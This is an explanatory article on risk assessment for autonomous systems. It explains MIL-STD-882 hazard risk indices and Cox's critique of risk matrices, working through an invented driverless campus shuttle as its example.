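# Quantitative and Qualitative Risk Assessment for Autonomous Systems, and the Limits of Hazard Risk Indices

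## What does it mean to rate a risk with a number or with a rank?

Risk assessment is the part of safety engineering in which people work out how a system could do harm, how bad the harm would be and how likely it is. Railways, chemical plants and aircraft makers have used it for decades, and engineers now also apply it to autonomous systems, which are vehicles, aircraft and robots that carry out a task without a person continuously steering them. In a quantitative assessment, the assessor expresses the result as a figure, such as one injury in so many hours of driving. In a qualitative assessment, the assessor sorts each danger into ordered classes of likelihood and severity, such as "remote" and "catastrophic", and reads a priority from a table of those classes. The code in the table is called a hazard risk index. Both approaches use the same terms, but Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive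 Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, observes that writers on AI often treat "hazard", "risk" and "threat" as interchangeable.

### Hazards, mishaps and risk

*System Safety* (2012), the US Department of Defense standard MIL-STD-882E, defines a hazard as a real or potential condition that could lead to a mishap, and a mishap as an event or series of events that results in unintentional death, injury or damage. For example, a driverless shuttle that carries passengers round a campus may fail to brake for a pedestrian. (All figures for the shuttle are invented.) The hazard is that the shuttle heads towards a pedestrian without braking, and the mishap is the collision that hurts the pedestrian. The hazard can occur without the mishap, because the pedestrian may jump clear. A causal factor is the mechanism that triggers the hazard, such as a burnt-out relay in the brake circuit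 or a vision program that misclassifies the pedestrian as a shadow.

Severity is the size of a mishap's potential consequences, and likelihood (which the Department of Defense calls "probability") is the chance that the mishap will occur. Risk is the combination of the two, so strictly a rating applies to the mishap rather than the hazard. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Safety Risk Matrices* likewise applies its tables to accidents, because a hazard has only the potential for harm.

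Exposure is the amount of operation over which harm could happen, in hours, miles or occasions. Car makers also use the word in a narrower sense. Under ISO 26262, the international standard for the safety of electronics in road vehicles, exposure is the probability of being in the driving situation where the hazard matters (Van Eikema Hommes, 2016, *Assessment of Safety Standards for Automotive Electronic Control Systems*). For the shuttle, that would be the share of its running time spent near pedestrians.

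She also found that the standards disagree about what a hazard is. The first edition of ISO 26262 includes only hazards caused by malfunctioning behaviour, meaning a failure or a departure from what the designers intended. Suppose the shuttle passes a parked van at its programmed speed, a child steps out, and full braking comes too late, although no part has malfunctioned. The Department of Defense's definition covers this case, but ISO 26262's may not. The difference matters for a vehicle whose worst accidents can happen when every part works as intended.

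### Failures per hour and failures per demand

To count failures, an assessor must first define what the system is required to do. In *Failures and Failure Classification*, Lundteigen and Rausand give the example of a shutdown valve that must close within 15 seconds and has failed if it takes 16. The shuttle's braking function fails when the shuttle does not stop short of a pedestrian it could have avoided.

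Engineers then express the frequency of failure in either of two units. A failure rate is the expected number of failures per unit of exposure, such as an hour or a mile. A probability of failure on demand is the chance that the function fails on an occasion when it is needed. IEC 61508, the general international standard for safety-related electronics, has a version of each: Analog Devices' *Safe vs Dangerous* lists them as the average frequency of a dangerous failure per hour and the probability of dangerous failure on demand. The number of demands per hour converts one into the other:

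failures per hour = demands per hour × probability of failure on demand

Suppose a pedestrian forces the shuttle to brake once in five hours, or 0.2 times an hour, and braking fails on one demand in 10,000. Braking then fails 0.2 × 0.0001 = 0.00002 times per hour, or once in 50,000 hours. If one failure in four injures someone, the mishap rate is 0.000005 per hour. A shuttle that runs 3,000 hours a year would injure a pedestrian about once in 67 years.

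If the same shuttle moves to a quiet business park, where a pedestrian forces it to brake once every fifty hours, its failure rate drops to a tenth of the campus rate even though its brakes are unchanged. This conversion assumes that demands are equally hard to meet in both places.

### A relay and a program

A relay is a switch worked by an electromagnet. Running many relays for a long time shows how often they fail. Suppose that 2,000 relays of one type each run for 5,000 hours and that 20 of them burn out or stick. That is 20 failures in ten million hours, or two per million hours, and the rate should hold for other relays from the same production line under similar use. IEC 61508 calls such a failure a random hardware failure, meaning one that occurs at a random time through degradation. *Systematic and random error in systems* (Ladkin, 2018) quotes the standard's explanation that parts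 degrade by many mechanisms and vary slightly in manufacture, so equipment made of many parts fails at predictable rates but at unpredictable times.

Lundteigen and Rausand note that a component's failure rate is constant only during its useful life, after the early failures of new parts and before wear sets in. They add that users often see higher rates than manufacturers suggest, partly because users also count failures caused by mistakes in design, installation and operation.

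Such mistakes produce what IEC 61508 calls systematic failures. A systematic failure follows deterministically from a certain cause, and only a change to the design, manufacturing process, procedures or similar factors will remove it. Replacing the unit with an identical one does not help. Every failure of a program is systematic because programs do not wear out.

On its first flight, on 4 June 1996, the Ariane 5 rocket veered off course, broke up and exploded about 40 seconds after the start of the flight sequence. According to the Ariane 501 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996), the failure originated in the two inertial reference systems, which measure the rocket's attitude and movement. They had identical hardware and software, and one was a backup for the other. The software came almost unchanged from Ariane 4, where it had worked well. It converted a value related to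 horizontal velocity into another number format. The project partners had left that conversion unprotected because they reasoned that the value would stay within bounds, but on Ariane 5's trajectory it exceeded them. According to extracts from the report kept at Universität Bielefeld, the standby unit shut down at 36.7 seconds and the active unit shut down for the same reason about 0.05 seconds later.

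A standby unit is a good defence against random failure. If each unit failed on one flight in 1,000, independently of the other, both would fail on one flight in a million (these odds are illustrative). But a second unit adds no protection against a fault that both share. Software, the Board wrote, "does not fail in the same sense as a mechanical system". This program never failed in this way on Ariane 4's flight path, but it would have failed on every flight along Ariane 5's, and that failure rate could not have been predicted from any number of Ariane 4 launches.

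Programs sometimes fail in service, and one can count the failures. In August 2023 a British air traffic control program stopped on a flight plan that contained a duplicate waypoint name. The backup took over, applied the same logic and stopped too, all within about 20 seconds, as Computer Weekly reported. More than 1,500 flights were cancelled. iTnews' *Duplicate waypoint name caused UK air traffic outage* described the plan as one in 15 million, based on the number of plans the software had processed. That figure is in a sense a failure rate. Lundteigen and Rausand explain that a systematic failure needs both an existing fault and a condition that triggers it; if the condition occurs at random, one can argue that the failures are random too. But the figure then estimates how often such a plan arrives, because the same software will stop every time it receives that plan.

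### Learned parts and stated conditions

A machine-learned component is a part whose behaviour engineers fitted to data, together with the processing around it. In the shuttle, this is the pedestrian detector, which consists of a neural network trained on labelled street images and the code that prepares each camera frame and sets the score that counts as a person. Khlaaf points out that the component's design determines how it learns but not what it learns. Engineers disagree about whether such a part can have a failure probability.

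An operational design domain is the set of stated conditions, such as places, speeds, weather and traffic, in which a system is meant to work. The shuttle's domain might be a single campus loop, below 25 kilometres per hour, in daylight and without snow. Khlaaf gives the example of a vehicle that is safe on a highway in clear weather, which does not justify using it on city streets or in a storm. Ariane's inertial units came without such a statement, and the Inquiry Board thought that stating their limits would have exposed the mismatch with the new trajectory.

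### Chance variation and lack of knowledge

Chance and lack of knowledge can both make a failure hard to foresee. Suppose we knew that the shuttle's probability of failure on demand was exactly one in 10,000. Over 100,000 demands we would expect ten failures, but we would usually see between four and 17. This chance variation is called aleatory uncertainty, and no further study of the shuttle would reveal the count in advance. In practice nobody knows the probability exactly. It might be one in 10,000 or one in 1,000. This lack of knowledge is called epistemic uncertainty, and more evidence can reduce it.

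The same probability can describe either how often something fails by chance or how likely engineers think it is that a fault exists. A relay might fail by chance on one trip in 100, while a program might have, in its engineers' judgement, one chance in 100 of containing a fault that stops it on every trip. Both are equally likely to fail on the first trip. But the relay has about a 90 per cent chance of completing ten trips without failure, and the program has a 99 per cent chance, because it either fails on the first trip or never fails in this way. After one trip without failure, the engineers can rule out that fault in the program, but they have learned almost nothing new about the relay.

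### Words, bands and figures

Likelihood and severity both need a scale, and the UK Ministry of Defence gives examples of three kinds. The last column of the table shows where the shuttle falls on each scale, for one vehicle on one route.

| Scale | Likelihood, Ministry's example | Severity, Ministry's example | The shuttle (invented) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qualitative | Frequent, Reasonably Probable, Remote or Extremely Remote | Minor, Significant, Severe or Catastrophic | Remote; Severe |
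| Semi-quantitative | Likely to occur once per year on one site | A single death | About once in 70 years; one person badly hurt |
| Quantitative | Between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 10,000 per year on one site | Between 1 and 10 Fatalities and Weighted Injuries | Between 1 in 100 and 1 in 10 per year; between 0.1 and 1 Fatalities and Weighted Injuries |

"Weighted Injuries" are injuries counted as fractions of a death. The quantitative example still uses bands, and the upper end of each band is typically ten times the lower end. For one pair of bands, multiplying the lower ends gives an expected harm of 0.00001 a year and multiplying the upper ends gives 0.001, so risks within the same pair can differ by a factor of 100.

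The apparent precision of a scale does not show where the estimate came from. The Ministry lists expert judgement, historical data and detailed modelling as possible sources, and an expert can guess a number as easily as a word. Van Eikema Hommes notes that experts often estimate probability subjectively when valid statistics are missing, as both ISO 26262 and MIL-STD-882E recommend. The Department of Defense generally prefers representative frequency data when they exist, and accepts verbal descriptions as necessary and appropriate when they do not. The Ministry suggests showing the uncertainty of an estimate by drawing it on the table with error bars instead of as a single point.

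Classes such as "Remote" and "Frequent" form an ordinal scale, which gives their order but not the distance between them. We can say that two hazards fall in the same class or that one ranks higher, count the hazards in each class, and find the median class. Even when the classes are numbered, adding, averaging or multiplying the numbers is not meaningful, because any other numbers in the same order would serve equally well. For example, the shuttle's failure to brake might score 4 for severity and 1 for likelihood, and a door closing on a passenger's arm might score 2 and 3. The products are 4 and 6, so the door ranks first. Renumbering the four severity classes as 1, 2, 5 and 10 keeps their order and changes nothing about either hazard, but the products become 10 and 6, so the braking failure now ranks first.

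Numbered classes support more arithmetic when each step stands for a fixed ratio. The Ministry reproduces a table from the International Maritime Organization in which the user adds a frequency score to a severity score, and the sum behaves as a logarithm of the risk. A "remote" event (3) with "catastrophic" results (4) scores 7, so it carries a tenth of the risk of a "reasonably probable" event (5) with "serious" results (3), which scores 8. Adding the two scores is valid because adding logarithms multiplies the quantities they represent. For the same reason, the scores of separate hazards can't be added to get the total risk. Two hazards that score 7 each have a combined score of about 7.3.

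## How is a hazard risk index built and used?

Analysts read a hazard risk index from a table called a risk matrix. The best-known matrix is in the US military standard MIL-STD-882. The Department of Defense has kept the method since the 1990s but has renamed the index twice.

### One index, three names

The term "hazard risk index" appears in the Department of Defense's *System Safety Program Requirements* (1993), edition C of the standard. An appendix contains two example matrices. The first uses codes that combine a severity number with a probability letter, so 1D means a catastrophic mishap of remote probability. The second uses numbers from 1, for the highest risk, to 20. The Department conceded that it had assigned these numbers "somewhat arbitrarily", but it gave each cell a different number to avoid the ties that multiplying class numbers would produce. For example, 2 × 6, 3 × 4 and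 4 × 3 all make 12, and such ties hide information that matters for setting priorities.

Each code has a suggested verdict, from "unacceptable" to "acceptable without review", and the two example matrices differ on three of the 20 cells. A frequent, marginal mishap (3A) is unacceptable in the lettered matrix but only "undesirable" in the numbered one, a rating that leaves the decision to the government office running the project. Codes 2D and 3C are undesirable in the lettered matrix and acceptable with review in the numbered one. The Department expected each project to agree on its own method with its contractors.

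The Department of Defense's *Standard Practice for System Safety* (2000), edition D, renamed the number from 1 to 20 a "mishap risk assessment value". It also had analysts estimate the probability of the mishap instead of the probability of the events that create the hazard, which they estimate under edition C. The campus shuttle fails to brake four times for every injury it causes, so edition C's definition gives a probability four times as high.

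In edition E, published in 2012, the Department of Defense renamed the index a "risk assessment code" and returned to codes such as 1D. The US Air Force's *Airworthiness (AW) Risk Assessment and Acceptance* (2017), a bulletin for offices that buy or modify aircraft, uses the new name with the numbers from 1 to 20. It gives "hazard risk index" as an alternative.

Edition E is still in use. Hales (2023), in *Department of Defense Joint System Safety Standards Working Group Status*, describes a working group that the Department set up in 2021 to decide whether to revise the standard or replace it with one from industry. On 27 September 2023 the Department issued a first change to edition E, mainly to cover harm to civilians in military operations. Hales lists no change to the risk tables. A year later, DeLuca and Vega (2024), in *MIL-STD-882E*, reported that specialists had found 62 gaps in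 the standard. The Air Force would write edition F in increments, but only if the working group recommended a revision and the Defense Standardization Council approved it. A US Air Force (2026) supplement dated 1 May 2026 still cites edition E.

### Severity categories

The Department of Defense standard MIL-STD-882E defines four severity categories by injury, financial loss and environmental damage. A mishap belongs in a category if it could meet any one of that category's criteria.

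| Category | Injury or illness | Monetary loss |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic (1) | Death or permanent total disability | $10 million or more |
| Critical (2) | Permanent partial disability, or at least three people in hospital | $1 million to under $10 million |
| Marginal (3) | One or more lost work days | $100,000 to under $1 million |
| Negligible (4) | No lost work day | Under $100,000 |

The money thresholds rose sharply between editions. Edition D, published in 2000, classed a loss of more than $1 million as Catastrophic. A crash that destroyed a $2 million vehicle and hurt nobody would therefore have been Catastrophic under that edition, but Critical under the 2012 edition.

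The analyst must also decide which mishap to rate. Edition C refers to the "worst credible" mishap and edition D to the "most reasonable credible" one. If the shuttle hit a pedestrian at 25 kilometres per hour, it would usually cause bruising or a broken bone, but it could kill. One solution is to rate several outcomes of the same hazard. The US Air Force tells its analysts to do this where necessary and to base the formal assessment on the mishap with the greatest risk.

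### Probability levels

Edition E has five probability levels for hazards that exist and a sixth, "Eliminated" (F), for hazards that designers have removed. The standard's main text defines the levels in words, and an appendix adds example numbers. The Air Force uses its own numbers.

| Level | Meaning for one item | Edition E, example probability | Air Force, probability per flying hour or sortie |
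|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent (A) | Likely to occur often in its life | 0.1 or more | 1 in 1,000 or more |
| Probable (B) | Will occur several times in its life | 0.01 to 0.1 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 |
| Occasional (C) | Likely to occur sometime in its life | 0.001 to 0.01 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 |
| Remote (D) | Unlikely, but possible | 0.000001 to 0.001 | 1 in a million to 1 in 100,000 |
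| Improbable (E) | So unlikely that it may never happen | Below 0.000001 | Below 1 in a million |

The words and the figures do not always match. In edition D, the Department of Defense defined a Probable mishap as one that "will occur several times" in the life of an item and also has less than a one-in-ten chance of occurring in that life. No mishap can meet both conditions, so two analysts could choose different levels for the same mishap, one by reading the words and the other by reading the figures.

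The unit of exposure matters even more. Edition D's figures apply to the whole life of one item. In edition E, the Department of Defense also allows other units, such as miles driven, flight hours or years of service, and requires each project to document the numerical definitions it uses.

### Choosing a level from data or from judgement

The US Air Force asks analysts to start with numerical estimates whenever practical and to document their calculations. They may assume a constant failure rate only when the cause justifies it, as with bird strikes or lightning. For parts that wear out, they need a rate that changes with age. If a numerical estimate is not practical, they may choose a level by its verbal description, but they must record their reasons and consider the numerical range assigned to that description.

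Analysts can rate the shuttle's brake relay from data. The relay fails twice per million hours, and the shuttle runs for 30,000 hours over its ten-year life, so the expected number of failures is 0.06. Suppose each failure goes unnoticed for one hour. The chance that a pedestrian forces the shuttle to brake in that hour is about one in five, one braking failure in four injures someone, and one injury in 100 is fatal. Multiplying these figures gives 0.00003 deaths over the shuttle's life, which falls in edition E's Remote band. The estimate holds only if mechanics replace the relay before it wears out.

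The relay accounts for about 2 per cent of the shuttle's assumed braking failures. Most of the rest come from the pedestrian detector, for which the team has no comparable record. In edition C, the Department of Defense warned that historical data cannot supply the failure probability of a software function, and it rated software separately, by how much control the software has.

If the team still has to choose a level for the whole braking function, it might go by the verbal definitions, call a fatal collision "unlikely, but possible" and choose Remote. But the team has also guessed that braking fails on one demand in 10,000, which implies 0.000005 injuries per hour. Over 30,000 hours that is 0.15 injuries and, at one death per 100 injuries, 0.0015 deaths, which falls in the Occasional band, one level higher. A useful rationale would include an explanation of the guess, the track tests and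 similar vehicles it was based on, and the team's reason for choosing one level over the other.

Early in a design, engineers may have no basis for estimating probability. The Department of Defense suggests in edition D that hazards be ranked by severity alone at that stage, when designers can still remove a hazard by choosing a different material or layout.

### The matrix and the people who accept the risk

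The matrix below shows the codes and risk levels of edition E, with the numbers from the Air Force's version in brackets.

| | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent | 1A High (1) | 2A High (3) | 3A Serious (7) | 4A Medium (13) |
| Probable | 1B High (2) | 2B High (5) | 3B Serious (9) | 4B Medium (16) |
| Occasional | 1C High (4) | 2C Serious (6) | 3C Medium (11) | 4C Low (18) |
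| Remote | 1D Serious (8) | 2D Medium (10) | 3D Medium (14) | 4D Low (19) |
| Improbable | 1E Medium (12) | 2E Medium (15) | 3E Medium (17) | 4E Low (20) |

A catastrophic mishap never rates below Medium unless the designers eliminate the hazard. The fatal shuttle collision has a probability of 0.0015 over the vehicle's life, so its risk is 1C, which is High.

The risk level determines who may accept the risk. In edition E, the Department of Defense refers to a separate instruction for the names of these officials, and the US Air Force lists them in its bulletin. A High risk goes to the component acquisition executive, the service's senior procurement official. A Serious risk goes to a program executive officer, who oversees a group of projects, and a Medium risk goes to the project manager. Low risks are accepted "as directed".

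The official must decide before the project exposes people, equipment or the environment to the hazard. For High and Serious risks, a user representative of equal rank must also formally agree. The Department defines acceptable risk as risk that the appropriate authority is willing to accept without further mitigation, but it sets no maximum rate of harm.

The risk level determines who must sign to accept the risk, so the choice of exposure unit can change who signs. The shuttle's fatal collisions occur at a rate of 0.00000005 per hour, which is Improbable under the Air Force's hourly bands. The code would then be 1E instead of 1C, and the project manager could accept the risk, even though the danger to pedestrians is the same.

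The Air Force similarly lets aircraft offices calculate mishap probability per flying hour or per sortie. It encourages offices with crewed aircraft to use sorties, which last more than an hour on average and so give a more cautious rating. It considers hourly rates justifiable for unmanned aircraft that stay airborne for many hours. Suppose such an aircraft flies 20-hour sorties and has two catastrophic mishaps per million hours. The mishap is Remote and the risk Serious when calculated per hour, but the probability per sortie is 20 times as high, which makes the mishap Occasional and the risk High.

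The code also leaves out how much the system will operate. For Serious and High risks, the Air Force therefore requires an estimate of expected future losses over a stated period. In its example, a hazard destroys one aircraft per 100,000 flying hours. A test programme of 100 hours and a fleet that flies 100,000 hours a year have the same code, but the programme has about one chance in 1,000 of losing an aircraft, while the fleet can expect to lose one a year.

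### The shuttle's entry in the hazard log

Once the team has an initial index, it looks for ways to reduce the risk. The Department of Defense lists five kinds of measure in order of decreasing effectiveness:

1. **Eliminate the hazard.** A fence round the route would keep pedestrians away from the shuttle, but people need to cross the campus.
2. **Alter the design.** The team lowers the speed limit to 12 kilometres per hour near crossings. It estimates that this cuts deaths and disabling injuries to a fifth and leaves the number of lesser injuries unchanged.
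3. **Add an engineered feature or device.** A radar triggers a separate emergency brake without using the camera or the pedestrian detector. The team assumes that it prevents nine in ten of the remaining collisions.
4. **Add a warning device.** The shuttle rings a bell as it approaches a crossing.
5. **Use signs, procedures, training or protective equipment.** The university puts up signs.

For catastrophic and critical mishaps, the Department advises against relying only on signs, training and similar measures. Training and warnings cannot move a mishap to the Eliminated level. The team claims no risk reduction for its bell and signs. The order of preference does not specify which measures suit each level of risk, and *Leveraging ISO 26262-2018 to Support MIL-STD-882E Compliance* (2025) criticises the standard for barely defining such measures.

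The next table shows how the two measures that the team counts affect three outcomes of the same hazard. Each figure is the expected number of occurrences over one shuttle's life, assuming that one injury in ten is permanently disabling.

| Mishap | Initial | With lower speed | With emergency brake as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Injury with lost work days | 0.15, 3A Serious | 0.15, 3A Serious | 0.015, 3B Serious |
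| Permanent partial disability | 0.015, 2B High | 0.003, 2C Serious | 0.0003, 2D Medium |
| Death | 0.0015, 1C High | 0.0003, 1D Serious | 0.00003, 1D Serious |

The fatal collision has the lowest Air Force number at the start (4) and at the end (8), so its number is used as the index for the hazard. Its severity category does not change because even a slow shuttle can kill. The emergency brake makes a death ten times less likely, but the code stays the same because edition E's Remote band spans a factor of 1,000. The log should therefore show the probability estimate beside the code.

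Edition E requires a hazard log with a minimum set of fields. The shuttle's entry might look like this:

| Field | Entry (invented) |
|---|---|
| Hazard | Shuttle heads towards a pedestrian without braking |
| Mishap | Collision that kills the pedestrian |
| Initial risk | 1C, High; 0.0015 deaths per vehicle life |
| Target risk | 1D, Serious; 0.00003 deaths per vehicle life |
| Event risk | 1D, Serious; public service with software version 2 |
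| Measures identified | Fence, lower speed, emergency brake, bell, signs |
| Measures selected | All except the fence |
| Verification | Speed limit checked on every vehicle; emergency brake stopped the shuttle in 182 of 200 track tests with the camera covered |
| Acceptance | Operator's managing director, with the agreement of the campus safety committee |
| Status | Open; review after any collision, near miss or software change |

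Target risk is the level of risk the project plans to reach. Event risk is the risk of a specified hardware and software configuration during a particular event, such as a trial or the start of service. The track tests support the assumption about the emergency brake only if radar and camera tend to miss different pedestrians in real traffic. If later experience shows that the risk is higher or lower than the level recorded in the log, the responsible official must accept the revised risk.

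### What the unmanned systems guide adds

A matrix ranks only the hazards that analysts have identified, and removing a vehicle's driver creates new ones. The Department of Defense's *Unmanned Systems Safety Guide for DoD Acquisition* (2007) supplements MIL-STD-882 for systems without an operator on board. According to the guide, a person in a crewed vehicle may be able to prevent a mishap at the last moment, but an unmanned system may have nobody in a position to do so.

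The Department lists nine "top level mishaps" to help analysts search for hazards. Each groups hazards that have different causes but the same outcome. Three concern weapons, and the others include abnormal movement, personnel injury and vehicle collision. The shuttle's failure to brake would come under vehicle collision, as would a lost radio link that left the shuttle rolling into a crossing.

The guide also introduces the term "authorized entity" for the person or machine with authority to direct the system. It includes machines because the operator may hand over control completely. If an entry in the shuttle's log depends on someone pressing a stop button, the team must therefore establish who that is and what information they have. In 2007 the Department had no quantifiable data on how many unmanned systems one person could operate, so an analyst who relied on a remote supervisor had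 to use judgement.

The guide centres on 30 safety precepts, which state aims and leave the solutions to designers. Operators should treat an unmanned system as unsafe until they can verify that it is in a safe state. A system that unexpectedly loses its command link should move to a predetermined state. Designers should also minimise single-point and common-cause failures that lead to High or Serious risks. The shuttle's radar brake serves this aim because it does not depend on the camera. When the Department compared the precepts with more than 115 policy documents and similar texts, it found 12 precepts that neither its own policies nor those of the individual services addressed, including the one on common-cause failures.

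The Department also warned that software loaded in the field can introduce failures, especially with no human in the loop. An index assigned to one version of the shuttle's software would need review after an update. None of this changes the matrix, and the guide offers no method for calculating how often an autonomous function will fail. The Department of Defense has since updated the guide with an *Unmanned System Safety Engineering Precepts Guide*.

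### Triage, records and signatures

A project may have hundreds of hazards and too few engineers to work on them all at once. An index lets the team start with the 1C hazards and leave the 3D ones for later, even without measured rates. When two hazards share a code, the Department of Defense suggests in edition C that managers compare their wider effects. For example, a small release of radioactive material may cause no direct physical damage but great social and political damage. How well the codes rank the hazards is a separate mathematical question.

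The index also gives the contractor and the customer a common record. Under edition E, both can access the hazard log, so the customer can see when a rating changes and ask for the evidence. Edition C's default contract terms require the contractor to telephone the government's safety representative within one working day of finding that a hazard's severity or probability has changed by one level.

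Contractors need such supervision partly because, as the Department warned project managers in edition C, they generally profit from hazards that creep into a design, since they can charge for the changes that remove them. The Department also told managers that they must justify the higher risks to the decision-makers, not to the safety specialists. So when an engineer rates a hazard as High, the project must either reduce the risk or ask a senior official to accept it by name.

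These uses mattered to the Department when it considered replacing MIL-STD-882. Hales reports that the working group found only one industry standard worth evaluating in detail, SAE International's GEIA-STD-0010. The group rejected it in December 2022, partly because it had no mandatory risk matrix, lacked sufficient criteria for tracking hazards, and did not require approval before people were exposed to hazards.

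## How far can the order given by a hazard risk index be trusted?

A team that works on its 1C hazards before its 3D hazards assumes that the codes put the larger risks first. Cox (2008), in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, tested this assumption mathematically by comparing the order of a risk matrix's ratings with the order of the hazards' expected losses. The expected loss of a mishap is its probability multiplied by the loss it would cause. Cox found that the two orders can differ, and that for some sets of hazards a matrix is "worse than useless" because its users would do better by ranking at random.

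### Ties and reversals in a small matrix

A matrix with four cells is enough to show the problem. Suppose probability and loss each run from 0 to 1, and each scale is divided at 0.5. A mishap above 0.5 on both scales is rated High, one below 0.5 on both is rated Low, and one in either of the other two cells is rated Medium. Eight to Late's *Cox's risk matrix theorem and its implications for project risk management* uses this kind of matrix to explain Cox's results. It assumes that hazards are spread evenly over both scales, with no link between probability and loss.

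Under these assumptions, three in eight pairs of hazards share a rating, so the matrix cannot order them. Another one in eight pairs has one High and one Low hazard. The ratings always order these pairs correctly, because the expected loss is at least 0.25 for a High hazard and at most 0.25 for a Low one. In the remaining half of the pairs, exactly one hazard rates Medium, and the ratings can give the wrong order. For example, a hazard with a mishap probability of 0.55 and a loss of 0.55 rates High, with an expected loss of 0.30, while one with a mishap probability of 0.95 and a loss of 0.45 rates Medium, with an expected loss of 0.43.

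Cox calls this poor resolution. He found that typical matrices can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, for example less than 10 per cent. Matrices also rank many of the other pairs correctly, but the user cannot tell which ones from the ratings alone.

Cox also describes "range compression", where very different risks get identical ratings. Under MIL-STD-882E, any mishap that could kill is Catastrophic, whether the shuttle hits one pedestrian or a queue of ten. Similarly, the top probability level has no upper limit on frequency. Krisper (2021), in *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales*, retells Cox's example of two fuel leaks, one that spills an ounce five times an hour and one that spills ten pounds once a week. Under MIL-STD-882C, both would arguably get the highest frequency rating, so the weekly leak would rank first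 because each spill is larger. But the one-ounce leak loses 52.5 pounds a week, more than five times as much.

The "worse than useless" case arises when probability falls as loss rises. Suppose each hazard in the four-cell matrix has a probability and loss that add up to 0.8. A hazard with 0.4 for both is rated Low and has an expected loss of 0.16. A hazard with 0.7 for one and 0.1 for the other is rated Medium but has an expected loss of only 0.07. Every Medium hazard in this set has a smaller expected loss than every Low hazard, so the matrix gets all of these comparisons wrong, while a coin toss would get half of them right on average.

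This example is extreme, but Eight to Late notes that many projects face both frequent small losses and rare large ones. The shuttle's failure to brake has that pattern too, since injuries are far more common than deaths.

### When ratings agree with expected loss

Cox then set a minimum condition for a matrix to agree at least roughly with expected loss. This condition, weak consistency, requires every mishap in the top level to have a larger expected loss than every mishap in the bottom level. He derived two rules from it.

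The first rule is that a High cell cannot share an edge with a Low cell. With loss on the horizontal axis and probability on the vertical axis, points with the same expected loss form a curve. The curve slopes downwards, because a larger loss needs a smaller probability to give the same product. If a Low cell lies immediately to the left of a High cell, one of these curves passes through the middle of their shared edge. Some points in the Low cell lie above that curve and some in the High cell lie below it, so some Low mishaps have larger expected losses than some High ones. A weakly consistent matrix therefore needs at least three levels.

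The second rule is that no High cell can be in the lowest row or column. If the scales start at zero, those cells include mishaps with an expected loss close to zero, which is less than the expected loss of some Low mishaps.

Cox added two conditions. Between-ness means that a small increase in probability and loss should not move a hazard directly from Low to High. Consistent colouring means that mishaps with equal expected losses should get equal ratings. No matrix can colour consistently everywhere, because the sloping curves of equal expected loss cut across its rectangular cells, so Cox required consistent colouring only for the top and bottom levels.

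As Eight to Late explains, these conditions allow only one arrangement for a three-level matrix of three by three or four by four cells. The left column and bottom row are Low. The top right cell of the smaller matrix, or the four top right cells of the larger one, are High, and all other cells are Medium. Even then, the levels are guaranteed to rank two hazards correctly only when one is High and the other is Low. If the cells are equal in size and hazards are spread evenly over them, such pairs make up about 12 per cent of random pairs in the smaller matrix and 22 per cent in the larger.

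Glen Alleman, who worked on crewed spaceflight, objected in a comment on the blog that probability and impact are distributions, so one cannot multiply them as single numbers. The blogger agreed but replied that Cox's rules apply wherever people define risk by such a formula. One can still calculate expected loss by multiplying a mishap's probability by the average loss when it happens, which partly answers the objection. But the average hides the difference between a mishap that always costs $1 million and one that usually costs nothing but occasionally costs $100 million.

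### A reversal in the military matrix

The next table applies Cox's test to MIL-STD-882E. It combines the Department of Defense's money thresholds with the example probabilities in the standard's appendix and assumes at most one loss in an item's life.

| Risk level | Smallest expected loss | Largest expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| High | $10,000 | No limit |
| Serious | $10 | No limit |
| Medium | Almost nothing | Just under $100,000, unless a single loss could exceed $100 billion |
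| Low | Almost nothing | Just under $1,000 |

The matrix passes the minimum test because every High mishap has a larger expected loss than every Low one. For all other pairs of levels, the ranges of expected loss overlap. If hazards were spread evenly over the 20 cells, only 7.5 per cent of random pairs would consist of a High and a Low.

The expected losses of Serious and Medium risks overlap, so the index can rank one mishap above another with a much larger expected loss. Suppose one mishap would cost $10 million and has a probability of two in a million over the item's life. It is Catastrophic and Remote (code 1D), so its risk is Serious. Its expected loss is $20. A second mishap would cost $9 million and has a probability of nine in 10,000. It is Critical and Remote (code 2D), so its risk is only Medium. Its expected loss is $8,100, or 405 times as much.

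Ranking hazards by something other than expected loss could be reasonable. *The Trouble With Risk Matrices* (Wall, 2011) argues that risk also depends on how strongly the decision-maker wants to avoid each outcome. A military service might accept many small losses to avoid one disaster, and the Department's rule that a catastrophic mishap never rates below Medium could reflect such a preference. But this does not justify the reversal above, because the decision-maker would have to mind losing $10 million 450 times as much as losing $9 million.

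### What finer bands repair

Much of this reversal comes from the width of the Remote band. If the same two probabilities applied per flying hour, the US Air Force's narrower bands would give the codes 1D and 2B. The first risk would be Serious and the second High, which is the correct order.

Logarithmic bands, like those in the International Maritime Organization's table, limit the errors. If every band on both scales spans a factor of ten and analysts add the two class numbers, two mishaps with equal scores can still differ in expected loss by almost a factor of 100. When the scores differ by one, the lower-scoring mishap can have almost ten times the expected loss of the other. When they differ by two or more, the order is always correct. Bands that span a factor of about three reduce the limits of 100 and ten to about ten and three, but they require twice as many classes.

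These limits don't apply to open-ended classes such as "death" or "Frequent", where range compression remains. They also assume that analysts put each mishap in the correct band. The shuttle team has enough data to place its relay within a factor of three, but its estimate for the pedestrian detector is a guess, and a finer scale would only make that guess look more precise.

Krisper notes that coarse scales are easier to judge and that people tend to avoid the extreme classes. One remedy is to add a class beyond the most extreme one the team expects to use.

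### One hazard or ten

The Department of Defense's definition of a hazard does not specify how finely a team should divide its list of hazards, and the division can change the codes. The shuttle team recorded failure to brake for a pedestrian as one hazard, coded 1C, with 0.0015 deaths expected over the vehicle's life. Suppose the team instead lists ten hazards, such as failing to brake for a child behind a parked van, for a cyclist at dusk or for a person in a wheelchair. If each accounts for a tenth of the deaths, each has a probability of 0.00015. All ten are then coded 1D and rated Serious, although the shuttle is as dangerous as before.

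In a US military project, the split would also let a less senior official accept the risk. A team can cause this without intending to, because engineers have good reasons to list causes separately. A parked van and poor light call for different remedies, and the log grows as engineers learn more about the system.

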